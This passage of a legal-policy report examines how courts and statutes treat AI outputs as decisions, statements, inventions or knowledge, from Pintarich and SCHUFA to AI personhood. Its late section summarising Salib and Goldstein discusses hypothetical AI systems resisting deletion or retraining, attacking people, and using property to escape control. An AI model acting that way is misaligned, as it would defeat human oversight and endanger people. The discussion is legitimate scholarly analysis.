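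Celantano testified that he had never decided to waive the interest and could not explain how the sentence about it had got into the letter. He had believed that he could not waive more than $75,000, though his authority had no limit. Pintarich argued that the ATO had used its power to waive interest when it sent the letter, and could not use it again to reach a worse result for him.

Two of the three judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, thought the letter naturally meant what Pintarich took it to mean. He still lost, because they held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of that conclusion. The letter could be the outward sign, but neither Celantano nor anyone else had reached a conclusion about the interest.

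Moshinsky and Derrington took this definition from a refugee case in which a tribunal member had signed his ruling shortly before further arguments arrived. He had clearly made up his mind, so the dispute was only about the outward act. The judges accepted that the definition might not suit every issue. In an earlier case about two rival applications to run a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day, a court had held that granting one meant refusing the other, even if nobody had thought about the refusal.

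The majority conceded that the result might seem unfair, but thought such a mismatch "unlikely to arise very often". At the hearing, the judges had asked whether Pintarich wanted to argue that the letter was a contract, or that the ATO could not go back on a statement he had relied on. When he tried to add these arguments, they held he was too late, because the ATO might have called different evidence. Either argument would have addressed the unfairness more directly than a dispute about the meaning of "decision".

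### Justice Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr would have ruled for Pintarich. He asked whether Celantano had acted within the ATO's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision. If an officer dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it unread, the ATO can't disown it, and Kerr saw no difference when software introduces the mistake. A court order is also a decision even if it doesn't express what the judge intended. Kerr's test would exclude a tax demand from a dog catcher, because it would not look like a valid decision.

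Kerr also argued more broadly that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" and must allow for decisions made without human thought, because departments were already using automated systems to decide cases in bulk. This goes further than the case required, because the ATO's software had only put a sentence in a letter and had not evaluated anything.

Kerr's narrower argument is better. Pintarich and his bank could read the letter but had no way to know what Celantano was thinking, and people can't plan around a rule that depends on something only the agency can know. Lord Mance had a similar reason for judging the cryptocurrency trades in *Quoine* objectively. However, Kerr did not discuss the three further statements of account that the ATO issued before Pintarich paid. All three showed interest still growing, which gave Pintarich some reason to check.

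Kerr's test could also be expensive for the public if a fault sent the same letter to 100,000 taxpayers. But Australian law sometimes lets agencies treat a seriously flawed decision as having no effect. The ATO chose not to rely on that rule.

Huggins (2018) reports in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* that the High Court refused to hear an appeal in October 2018. Huggins doubts that such cases will stay rare and cites a 2017 count of 29 legal provisions across 11 federal agencies that expressly let computers make decisions.

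### A careful machine and a careless official

Suppose an AI system reads a taxpayer's whole application, assesses it against the statute and writes ten pages of reasons. One office automatically sends out the result under the Deputy Commissioner's name. In another office, an official approves the result without opening the file.

| | Majority's test | Kerr's test |
|---|---|---|
| The office sends the AI system's result automatically | No decision, because no official reached a conclusion | A decision, if this is how the office normally works |
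| An official approves the result unread | Probably a decision, because she concluded that the applicant should get whatever the system recommended | A decision |

The statute gives the power to the Commissioner and his delegates, and the majority looked for a conclusion reached by one of them. It would therefore not help the first office if the AI system went through a mental process of its own, as a functionalist might say it did. A retired judge who studied the file as a favour would not have decided it either, for the same reason. The majority's rule therefore works as a human-source test, whether or not a machine's internal processes count as mental.

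The second row is awkward for the majority because this official did reach a conclusion about interest, however little thought she gave it, whereas Celantano reached none. The trial judge in *Pintarich* required more, namely "deliberation, assessment and/or analysis", and the official would probably fail that standard. The majority's wording would count her click while disregarding ten pages of analysis by a machine.

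The click may still be unlawful, because a court can set aside a decision if the official ignored matters the statute required her to consider. The first office has a legal problem even under Kerr's test, because a decision that exists may still lack authority. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for officials who commission federal bills, states that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision.

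### Statutes that treat a program's act as an official's

Parliament usually gives that authority through a deeming provision, which treats the program's output as the decision of a named official. Australian Acts contained 46 such provisions by 2024 (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*). A deeming provision attributes a machine's act to a person, much as the law can make a company liable by attributing an employee's knowledge to it.

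The most ambitious example concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for disabled Australians. Parliament passed the amending Act on August 19, 2026 (NDIS Commission, *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026*, 2026). The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that the chief executive of the agency running the scheme may arrange for computer programs to take certain actions, and that the law treats these actions "for all purposes" as the chief executive's own. They can include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind.

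A program can do the things on this list only after the chief executive publishes an instrument that identifies particular circumstances and the answer that must always follow from them. The circumstances must be objective enough for a program to detect, and every other case goes to a human. For example, the agency can't pay a claim unless the chief executive is "satisfied" that it arrived in time. Although satisfaction is a state of mind, the program only has to compare two dates to decide whether this requirement is met.

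The chief executive thus does the thinking once, in advance. The majority in *Quoine* likewise looked for B2C2's knowledge in what its programmer was thinking when he set the price. An arrangement like this is hard to avoid for routine claims, because the agency processes more than 660,000 a day. Spending one minute on each would take nearly 1,500 people working full time.

The AI system that weighed the taxpayer's application would not qualify under such a scheme, because nobody had fixed its answer beforehand. However, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026) warns that Senate committees will check whether a program inflexibly applies predetermined criteria to decisions that should depend on the merits of each case. A capable AI system might avoid that fault by considering each case individually, but the NDIS scheme does not permit this.

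Deeming would not fully protect someone in Pintarich's position either. If the chief executive is satisfied that a program's action was not "correct or preferable", he or she can replace it and backdate the replacement to the day of the original. A disabled person who had spent money relying on an approval could prove that a decision existed and still lose the benefit of it.

While the bill was before Parliament, Brennan and colleagues called its breadth unprecedented in Australian law. They would generally leave discretionary decisions to humans unless automating them clearly benefits the person affected. Their objection is not very persuasive when the automated task is checking dates. It is stronger against the minister's power to extend automation to other parts of the scheme without a new Act, although Parliament can veto each extension.

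Australia still has no general statute on automated decisions. In 2023, the royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, recommended a consistent framework. In July 2026, the government said that the Attorney-General would lead work on such a framework, according to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), introduced on September 7, would require human oversight of high-risk decisions. A narrower duty to be open about automated decisions begins on December 10, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making* (2026).

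### Article 22 and the *SCHUFA* ruling

The lack of human thought meant that there was no decision in *Pintarich*, but European data-protection law treats it as a reason to protect the person affected. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

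A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having one business calculate and another decide. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA said little and maintained that its customers made the decisions.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender can't explain the score and SCHUFA, the agency that produced it, would not have to. The court applied a function test for what counts as a decision. It looked at the score's effect on the applicant and did not require anyone at SCHUFA to have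 reached a conclusion about the loan.

The ruling also weakens the defence that a human makes the final decision. If a bank employee signs every refusal but nearly always follows the score, SCHUFA has already made the decision that matters.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the European Union, then replaced it with new provisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 5, 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the new rules as a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. An organisation must give people information about the decision, let them respond to and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

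Human review before a decision can therefore take the case outside these rules, and human review afterwards is one of the safeguards. An employer that wants to avoid the safeguards has an incentive to add a reviewer who does very little, so a lot depends on what counts as "meaningful" review.

The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, asks in *Meaningful human involvement* whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. In 2019 the ICO said that reviewers must weigh and interpret a system's recommendation and not apply it routinely. Its newer guidance was still a draft in March 2026, and on November 13 the ICO described its guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

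These requirements can fail separately. Since 2024, Australian assessors have used a tool to determine how much help older people need at home, and Brennan and colleagues report that the assessors must accept its result, however carefully they read a file. The official who approved the tax result without reading it could have changed it, but never considered whether to. Neither would pass the British test, although the *Pintarich* majority would probably find that the tax official had made a decision.

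A review should count only if the reviewer has the evidence as well as the recommendation, enough time to compare them, and permission to disagree without justifying each disagreement to a manager. Time is the easiest of these to check. An official who approves 400 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day spends an average of 68 seconds on each, which may be enough to confirm a date but not to weigh a hardship claim.

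### How closely people check

The available evidence suggests that many reviews fall short. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the ICO examined recruitment tools at more than 30 employers and found that the employers often relied on the tools without effective human oversight. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently. These findings concern how employers organise the work and don't measure how often a reviewer who does look at a case notices a mistake.

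How often a reviewer agrees with a system is poor evidence of whether they read the files. Suppose the system gets 20 of every 1,000 cases wrong. A perfect reviewer would agree with it 98% of the time, and one who approves everything unread would agree 100% of the time. A regulator could easily miss that difference, especially since a careful reviewer will also make some mistakes. It would learn more by having the organisation plant 50 wrong recommendations among the real ones, and stop them before they take effect. A careful reviewer might catch 40, while one who doesn't read the files would catch none.

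As systems improve, it becomes harder to define what makes a human reviewer competent. If a system judges hardship claims more accurately than the official who reviews its decisions, she will often be wrong when she disagrees with it. But she may still notice that the system never received a medical report, or that it confused the applicant with a relative of the same name. She can be competent to find such errors without being the better judge overall, if she can see the file and contact the applicant.

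## Whether the doctrines assume the same theory of mind

So far, this report has illustrated the rules on patents, evidence, liability and official decisions with separate examples. Applying all these rules to a single AI system makes it easier to see whether they assume the same thing about minds.

Suppose a hospital's AI system reads a patient's chest scan and reports that a spot on her lung measures nine millimetres and is harmless. In fact it is a tumour. The system has also proposed a new method of detecting tumours, which compares the tissue around a spot in two scans taken a year apart. The hospital applies for a patent on the method. The patient wants to sue, and she asks the system whether she has a case before she finds a lawyer. A benefits agency that uses the same system automatically refuses her disability claim because of the report.

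| Rule | Question | Answer | Kind of rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American patent eligibility | Could a person do the same job mentally? | Yes, if the court describes the method as comparing two scans | Function test | To keep basic ways of thinking free for everyone |
| European and British patents | Does the method solve a technical problem? | Uncertain, since measuring tissue is technical but diagnosis may not be | Function test | To reserve patents for technology |
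| Inventorship | Did a human being conceive the method? | No, if the system supplied the whole idea | Human-source test | To identify the first owner and reward human ingenuity |
| American hearsay rule | Did a person assert that the spot was harmless? | No | Human-source test | To let lawyers test what people say |
| Proposed Rule 707 | Would a person need to be an expert to say so? | Yes, so whoever offers the report must show that it is reliable | Function test | To protect jurors from unreliable opinions |
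| Attorney-client privilege | Did the patient consult a lawyer in confidence? | No | Human-source test | To encourage clients to be frank with their lawyers |
| Deceit | Did anyone behind the report disbelieve it? | Probably not | Attribution rule | To hold people responsible for lies |
| Negligence | Did the hospital take reasonable care? | It depends on how the hospital tested and supervised the system | Objective standard | To compensate people for careless harm |
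| Official decisions in Australia | Did an official reach a conclusion? | No, though a statute may treat the system's output as an official's | Human-source test | To settle who has used a public power |

### The charge of inconsistency

In the first row, the system carries out a mental process. Further down, it can't invent, assert or decide anything. A critic could turn this contrast into an argument:

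1. American courts treat a computer's analysis of data as a mental process.
2. Only something that thinks can carry out a mental process.
3. American courts also hold that machines cannot conceive inventions or make statements, because machines do not think.
4. The courts therefore hold both that machines think and that they don't, so at least one of these doctrines is wrong.

The second premise is false, and the third misstates the main reasons for the rules, though the premises have some support. Hattenbach and Snyder, writing about AI patents in 2018, concluded that one line of cases seems to rule out patents on technology that replicates human thought. On inventorship, Blaszczyk's *Impossibility of Artificial Inventors* quotes the scholar Daryl Lim, who wrote that only natural persons can conceive an invention because AI "has no mind to speak of".

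### What a "mental process" requires

In patent law, a mental process is one that a person could perform in their head. Just Security's *Changing the Story* notes that the main reason for excluding such processes from patents is preemption. That concern does not depend on whether the machine thinks.

*Against Coercion* (2026) applies functionalism to AI. On its account, a system that produces the same results as a person has the same mental states only if its internal states also play the same causal roles. A pocket calculator can work out that a spherical tumour nine millimetres across has a volume of about 382 cubic millimetres. Patent law treats that calculation as a mental process because a person could do it on paper, but no sensible functionalist would say that the calculator believes anything about the tumour.

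The two tests can also conflict in the other direction. If an AI system had every internal state that functionalists require for thought, and compared ten million scans in an hour, a functionalist could say that it was thinking. An examiner at the US patent office might still find no mental process, because no human mind could practically do the work.

The office's classifications don't follow any theory of mind. Borella points out that it treats comparing the BRCA1 and BRCA2 gene sequences as mental, even though this involves tens of thousands of DNA base pairs, and treats inspecting network packets as non-mental. He is probably right that this distinction makes little technical sense, and such an inconsistent distinction is poor evidence that anyone has adopted functionalism. But Borella overstates the difference between minds and machines when he contrasts thoughts with physical changes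 in silicon, because brains also work by physical changes and functionalists deny that the material matters.

Even a court that adopted functionalism would have to choose a version. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that the theory does not settle whether AI agents have beliefs and desires until someone specifies which functional roles define those states. It argues that agents built on language models can qualify if the roles come from everyday generalisations about belief and desire. A program that only sorts scans probably would not qualify, because it has nothing much like a desire.

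### Why machines cannot invent or make statements

The Federal Circuit rejected the AI system DABUS as an inventor because the Patent Act requires an inventor to be an "individual", and machine output is not hearsay because Rule 801 covers only statements by a "person". Proof that a machine could think would not change either result.

The policy reasons for the doctrines don't depend on whether machines have minds either. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Blaszczyk defends requiring a human inventor partly by arguing that patents exist to benefit people. In its 2024 guidance, since withdrawn, the patent office required a human inventor but accepted that AI systems may do inventive work, and those two positions are consistent.

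Companies are a useful comparison. Blaszczyk quotes Lord Coke, an English judge, who wrote in 1612 that corporations cannot commit treason or be excommunicated, "for they have no souls". American courts now convict companies of crimes that require intention, but they still refuse to treat a company as an inventor. People don't generally take this to mean that the courts hold two theories of the corporate mind. The courts attribute an employee's intention to the company so that they can punish the company, and they credit an invention to the employee who conceived it.

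Some arguments do rest on a view about minds. Judge Millett's remark in the copyright case that machines "lack minds" would be wrong about any machine that had one, and Lim's reason for excluding AI inventors would also fail for that machine. A lawyer who argued in one case that computers think as people do, and in another that they can't conceive anything because they don't think, would be inconsistent.

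The hospital still has a practical grievance, because it may lose its patent on the grounds that the method is too much like thinking and that no person thought of it. Losing on both grounds is harsh but logically consistent, since eligibility concerns what the method does and inventorship concerns where it came from. Quinn Emanuel's *Developments in the Patentability of AI Inventions and AI-Assisted Inventions* rightly calls these problems "related, but distinct".

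A patent claim that includes a mental process can still be eligible. JD Supra's *Significance of Inventor Contributions* discusses a claim with a step of identifying a drug compound by evaluating a neural network's outputs. That step is a mental process, but the claim also includes making the compound, which the article treats as a practical application.

### Legal words as tools

A broader reply to the charge is that lawyers give words whatever meaning suits a rule. In 1893 the US Supreme Court classified tomatoes as vegetables for a customs tariff, although they are botanically fruits. On this view, "mental process" and "conception" can likewise serve different legal purposes without sharing a theory of mind.

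Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, wrote the classic account of how lawyers use statements they know to be untrue. *Constitutional Fictions* quotes his definition of a legal fiction as either a statement made "with a complete or partial consciousness of its falsity" or "a false statement recognized as having utility". In the eighteenth century, a man from Minorca sued the island's governor in England, and the judges took jurisdiction by pretending that Minorca was in London, which deceived nobody. Fuller thought of fictions as scaffolding, to be removed once they had served their purpose.

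Borella calls the mental-process rule a legal fiction, and the description fits when a judge says that a computer's comparison really is mental. The Australian provision that treats a program's output as the chief executive's own state of mind is a clearer example. But if "mental process" is just shorthand for "something people can do in their heads", it has a technical meaning, and applying it to software isn't false. *Legal fictions and the limits of legal language* (2013) reports that Fuller saw legal fictions as one case of something found in many specialised languages.

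In a 1949 essay, the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a sentence such as "he hit her" primarily ascribes responsibility for what happened, much as a verdict does, rather than describing it. In the scan example, a judge who finds that the hospital "knew" its report was false would therefore be holding the hospital responsible, not describing the contents of any mind.

Geach (1960), in *Ascriptivism*, replied that people can tell whether an act was intentional without deciding whom to blame. He told a story about a man who fell out of a coconut palm and killed a bystander. The victim's brother demanded the man's life in return, so the chief told him to climb the tree and fall on the culprit. The brother declined. He could see the difference between falling on someone deliberately and by accident, even though his moral code punished both.

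Geach also had a logical objection, which matters more in court. Suppose a judge tells jurors that the hospital is liable if it knew the report was false. In saying this, the judge isn't holding the hospital responsible for anything. But the jurors' later finding that the hospital knew establishes liability only if "knew" means the same there as in the instruction, so "knew" can't just mean "is responsible".

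Hart accepted Geach's criticism and disowned the essay. In *Geach and Ascriptivism*, Duarte d'Almeida (2016) thinks the criticism was not a good reason to disown it, because theories like Hart's are about what speakers do when they utter a sentence on its own. That may save Hart's account of verdicts, but jurors still need a test for "knew" before they can reach a verdict.

The essay's idea of defeasibility helps them more. Hart thought that lawyers often define a concept by what defeats it, so that an act counts as intentional unless there was an accident, a mistake, duress or something similar. Loui (1995) reports in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism* that critics have found this the most agreeable part of the essay. A court could use this idea to ask whether the hospital had shown that a false report was a malfunction, without deciding whether the system believed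 what it reported.

### When people forget the fiction

Treating mental words purely as tools causes trouble because people also rely on their ordinary meaning. Fuller warned that a fiction is entirely safe only while its users know it is false. The Solicitor General seems to have forgotten this in *Benson* when he inferred, from the fact that a person could convert the numbers, that a computer follows the same procedures. An examiner can make a similar mistake by taking the word "tool" as proof that an AI system's user had the idea.

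Jurors are especially likely to understand words for mental states in their ordinary sense. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026), which proposes measuring the "functional intentionality" of AI systems, cites research on the tension between everyday and legal concepts of intention. If an expert testified that a sales agent had scored highly on such a measure, some jurors would conclude that the agent meant to cheat people, however carefully the expert had defined "functional intentionality".

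How much harm comes from giving mental terms a technical meaning depends on the rule. Refusing a patent carries no stigma, so a technical meaning of "mental" does little harm beyond confusing applicants. The public takes a conviction for knowingly deceiving investors to mean that somebody lied, so a special meaning of "knowingly" that nobody outside the court understood would mislead them. Ordinary meaning also matters when people have to plan around official acts, as in Pintarich.

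### Assumptions that capable AI puts under strain

AI threatens some of these rules by changing what machines do and how people use them, which makes the rules' factual assumptions outdated. None of the assumptions in the table is about machine minds.

| Assumption | Rules that need it | Rules that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Machines only measure or record | The exclusion of machine output from the hearsay rule, and the comparison of AI to laboratory equipment in inventorship | American patent eligibility and proposed Rule 707, which both allow for machines that evaluate |
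| Outputs trace back to a programmer's choices | The majority's test of knowledge in *Quoine*, and Australian deeming provisions based on answers fixed in advance | Lord Mance's objective test, and strict product liability |
| A person checks the result | Negligence rules that rely on professional supervision, and the *Pintarich* majority's definition of a decision | The *SCHUFA* ruling, which looks at how strongly a lender relies on a score |

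The hospital's report contains both a measurement, which a technician could check by scanning an object of known size, and an evaluation ("harmless"), which can't be checked that way. The hearsay rule treats both as machine output. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Authenticity on Trial* argues that this approach suits systems that passively record data, but not generative AI, which developers often optimise for plausibility. It warns that the requirement of a human declarant could become a loophole. Output from systems that do more than record data still falls outside the rule, because no person made the assertion, so jurors go without a protection they needed less when machines only recorded data.

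In its draft note on Rule 707, the evidence committee admits that the inability to cross-examine AI "is a concern". It recommends that judges consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. This warning may make jurors more cautious, but it won't help them tell accurate output from inaccurate output.

The second assumption fails in a different way. The judges in *Quoine* could examine the programmer's reasons, but here the court may find nobody whose reasons it can examine. The scan reader's developers chose its training data and objective, but nobody chose the word "harmless" for this patient. The committee's draft note attributes some unexplainable results to a machine that "has developed the ability to program itself". That exaggerates what happens in training, where a procedure designed by people adjusts the model's weights, but it does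 identify the problem for a rule that depends on a programmer's thoughts.

*Operational Agency* (2026) shows how hard this assumption is to give up. It proposes an open legal fiction that lets a court treat an AI system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for a guilty state of mind, then trace that purpose back to the developer and the company using the system. This works if the developer built the system to maximise sales by any means. It is less convincing if the system acquired a goal in training that its developer had tried to prevent, because the goal is then evidence of the system's behaviour but not of the developer's intent.

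Organisations can make the third assumption true again by paying people to check, though a signature alone isn't enough. Suppose the system misses five of every 100 tumours, and a radiologist who normally finds 70% of tumours rereads every scan it clears. She would catch three or four of the five if her mistakes were unrelated to the system's, but she might catch none, even after reading each scan carefully, if both tend to miss the same faint tumours.

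## Proposals for redrawing the lines

Legislators can fix these rules one at a time, as the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act would do for American patents. Other proposals would change several fields of law by basing rules on their purposes, specifying by statute to whom a machine's acts are attributed, giving AI systems legal personality, or explicitly reserving some acts for people.

### Writing the purpose into the rule

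A legislature could replace words such as "mental" with the reason for the rule. Electronic commerce offers a precedent. Laws that required a signature were written with pen and paper in mind. In 1996 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model trade laws, proposed accepting an electronic method instead if it reliably identified the signer and showed that they approved the document. UNCITRAL (2025) calls this approach functional equivalence. The drafter identifies the purpose of a human-centred requirement and then specifies another way to meet it.

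The table applies the same method to three of the rules that cause trouble for AI.

| Rule | Question now | Question about purpose |
|---|---|---|
| American patent eligibility | Could a person do this mentally? | Would the patent stop others from reasoning in an ordinary way, with or without a computer? |
| Hearsay | Did a person assert this out of court? | Has the other side had a fair chance to test the source of this conclusion? |
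| Official decisions in Australia | Did an official reach a conclusion? | Would a reasonable recipient take this as the agency's final answer? |

The second question would catch the model that averages three bystanders' guesses about a car's speed, because nobody can test the guesses. The third is close to Justice Kerr's proposal in *Pintarich*.

Rewriting the patent rule would help less than it seems to, because "reasoning in an ordinary way" can be stretched as easily as "mental process". Suppose a hospital seeks a patent on any computer that compares two chest scans taken a year apart. Radiologists already compare scans, so the patent would take a lot from them. A patent on one particular way of measuring the tissue around a spot would take little. The new test would at least direct the judge to the breadth of the claim, but the judge would still have to decide how broad a claim can be.

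Some rules also have several purposes. In patent law, the conception requirement identifies a patent's first owner and rewards human ingenuity. When an AI system supplies the whole idea, the engineers who ran it are sensible owners but showed no ingenuity, so a drafter would have to choose between the two aims. For hearsay, a strict testability requirement would exclude some human statements that courts now admit, such as a dying victim's account of an attack. It would also exclude a model's answer once the developer had withdrawn that version. An ordinary statute also cannot change a defendant's Sixth Amendment right to confront witnesses.

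The method fails for crimes that require knowledge. The word "knowingly" is meant to limit punishment to people who deserve it. If jurors instead had to decide whether the defendant deserved punishment, they would be answering a vaguer question and would still need to find out what the defendant knew.

### Contracts that nobody read

A statute can also give a transaction legal effect even though no human thought about it. The American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 does this for contracts. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, which reproduces the uniform text, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person who takes an action,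 such as clicking "buy", that the person has reason to know will complete the deal.

If a carmaker's computer detects that brake pads are running low and orders more, and the supplier's computer accepts, neither company can escape the contract by proving that none of its staff knew about the order. The drafters reasoned that the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machines. They foresaw that programs might one day learn and rewrite their own instructions, and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happened. They did not change the law of mistake, so section 14 would not have settled a dispute like *Quoine*.

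UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 for countries to enact if they wish. Article 5 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 attributes a system's action to the person the parties agreed on or, if they agreed on no one, to the person who used the system for that action. A court identifies that user from objective facts, such as who controlled the system's settings and who benefited, rather than from the user's state of mind. It cannot deny attribution because the result was unexpected.

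Article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which is optional, covers unexpected actions by automated systems. The other party can't rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Suppose a hotel's AI agent usually sells rooms for about $200 but sells one for $2, which the hotel could not reasonably have expected. A guest who knew, or should have known, that the hotel did not expect that price can't hold the hotel to it.

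| The agent's offer | Could the hotel reasonably have expected it? | Should the guest have known that the hotel didn't? | Can the guest insist on the price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 in a quiet week | Yes | No | Yes |
| $120 because of an obscure fault | No | No, since it looks like a sale | Yes |
| $2, with no promotion | No | Yes | No |

In *Quoine*, article 8 would probably have prevented B2C2 from relying on sales at 250 times the market rate, whether or not the buyers' mistake concerned a term of the contract. B2C2's best argument would have been that the parties' agreement overrides the article, since the exchange's terms made filled orders irreversible.

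The first condition will be harder to apply when users know that their AI agents sometimes behave oddly. If an agent makes one absurd offer in 10,000 and the hotel sends 100,000 offers a month, the hotel should expect about ten absurd offers a month, though it can't predict which offers they will be. If a court treated this general expectation as enough to fail the condition, the hotel would lose protection just because it had measured its agent's error rate. Courts would do better to ask whether the hotel could have expected the particular offer in dispute.

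UNCITRAL also considered a rule for disputes that depend on what a party knew or intended. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation, much as the majority did in *Quoine*. The drafters dropped the idea because national requirements vary widely, and left it to judges to identify the relevant factors.

Article 10 provides that nobody escapes the consequences of breaking a rule merely because they used an automated system. This does not cover an offence that requires knowledge when nobody had that knowledge, because then nobody has broken the rule. Attribution suits contracts because the court mainly has to decide who bears a loss. If a statute attributed guilty knowledge in the same way, someone could go to prison for a lie they did not know about.

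Adoption of the Model Law may be slow. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the European Commission was considering whether to integrate it or to rely on recommendations and voluntary contract terms. Businesses could act sooner by writing their own rules into contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of terms they could use. The European Law Institute had not approved the draft when it circulated in May.

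### Legal personality for AI systems

A more radical statute might let a registered AI system own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. The Law Commission describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and duties that can differ from one kind of person to another. Companies, Indian temples and a river in New Zealand all have some form of it, though none of them has a mind. Courts use legal personality to decide who is a party to a contract and whose assets must pay a judgment, and they can decide both without knowing whether the party feels or understands anything.

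The Law Commission says that granting AI systems legal personality might fill gaps in liability, encourage innovation by separating developers from their systems' debts, and give the systems themselves a reason to avoid causing harm. It also warns that developers could use AI systems as "liability shields", and that it would be complicated to let a system hold enough money to make claims against it worthwhile.

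The protection from liability that critics of legal personality for AI fear is largely the same thing that supporters say would encourage innovation. Suppose a developer registers a warehouse robot as a legal person and gives it £10,000. The robot injures a visitor, who wins £2 million in damages. If only the robot is liable, the visitor recovers 0.5% of the award. Parliament could require insurance or keep the developer liable as well, but either measure could compensate the visitor just as easily if the robot were not a legal person. Legal personality would help mainly when no human or company can be identified, and an abandoned system may have no money to pay damages.

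Granting an AI system legal personality would also not establish the state of mind required for a crime. Unlike a company, an AI system has no employees whose knowledge a court could attribute to it, so prosecutors would have to show that the system itself knew something.

### Rights as a safety measure

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) defends legal personality for AI on different grounds. It considers future systems that match people in ability and pursue their own goals. Today's law treats such a system as property, so its owner may delete or retrain it whenever its goals turn out to be wrong. The system therefore has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to strike first. The paper models this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma with invented payoffs.

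| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000, although both would prefer the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment changes little, because it already expects people to shut it down. A treaty not to fight would be worthless, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

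Courts can enforce small bargains, however, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. In the model, each bargain is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 of them, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could get from a successful surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give these systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs. They think consciousness is irrelevant as long as the systems respond to incentives.

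The result depends on how much the parties value future bargains. If each bargain were worth 0.1% less to a party than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, and attacking would again be the better choice. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack also remains a stable outcome after the change, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. They argue that granting rights would help by signalling that people intend to trade.

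Some proposals would deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. Letting an AI system own property would make its duties enforceable, since it would have assets to lose. For instance, it might have to record how it used its computing power and pay penalties based on how much a violation helped it gain power, even if the violation had not yet hurt anyone.

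The obvious danger is that a system could use its wealth to become too strong to need people. Salib and Goldstein answer that a weak system would gain too little to matter, and that a moderately powerful one would attack anyway if it had no rights, so at worst rights delay the conflict. They overlook systems that people can control only with continual effort. Money for computing power or human helpers might be what such a system needs to escape, so granting it property could cause the conflict that the rights were supposed to prevent.

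### Laws against AI personality

Some American states have already banned AI personhood. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that legislators in 12 states have introduced bans since 2022 and that four states have enacted them: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Idaho's law was aimed mostly at preventing rights for animals and the environment. The bans change little for now, because AI systems have no legal personality, but they stop judges from recognising it. In March 2026 the Oklahoma House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

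Several newer bills rest on the claim that AI isn't sentient. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would declare AI systems non-sentient and, "as a result", deny them personality. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* also combines a declaration of non-sentience with a denial of personality. Passing a law can't make a machine non-sentient, and legal personality neither requires sentience nor follows from it. Companies are persons without being sentient, and Idaho expressly denies personality to animals, many of which are sentient.

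Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, offers a different basis for limiting personhood, tracing American rights such as free speech to beliefs about the created nature of human beings. That may be a reason to deny AI systems the rights of citizens, but it is a weaker reason to deny them a bank account, which companies have long been able to hold.

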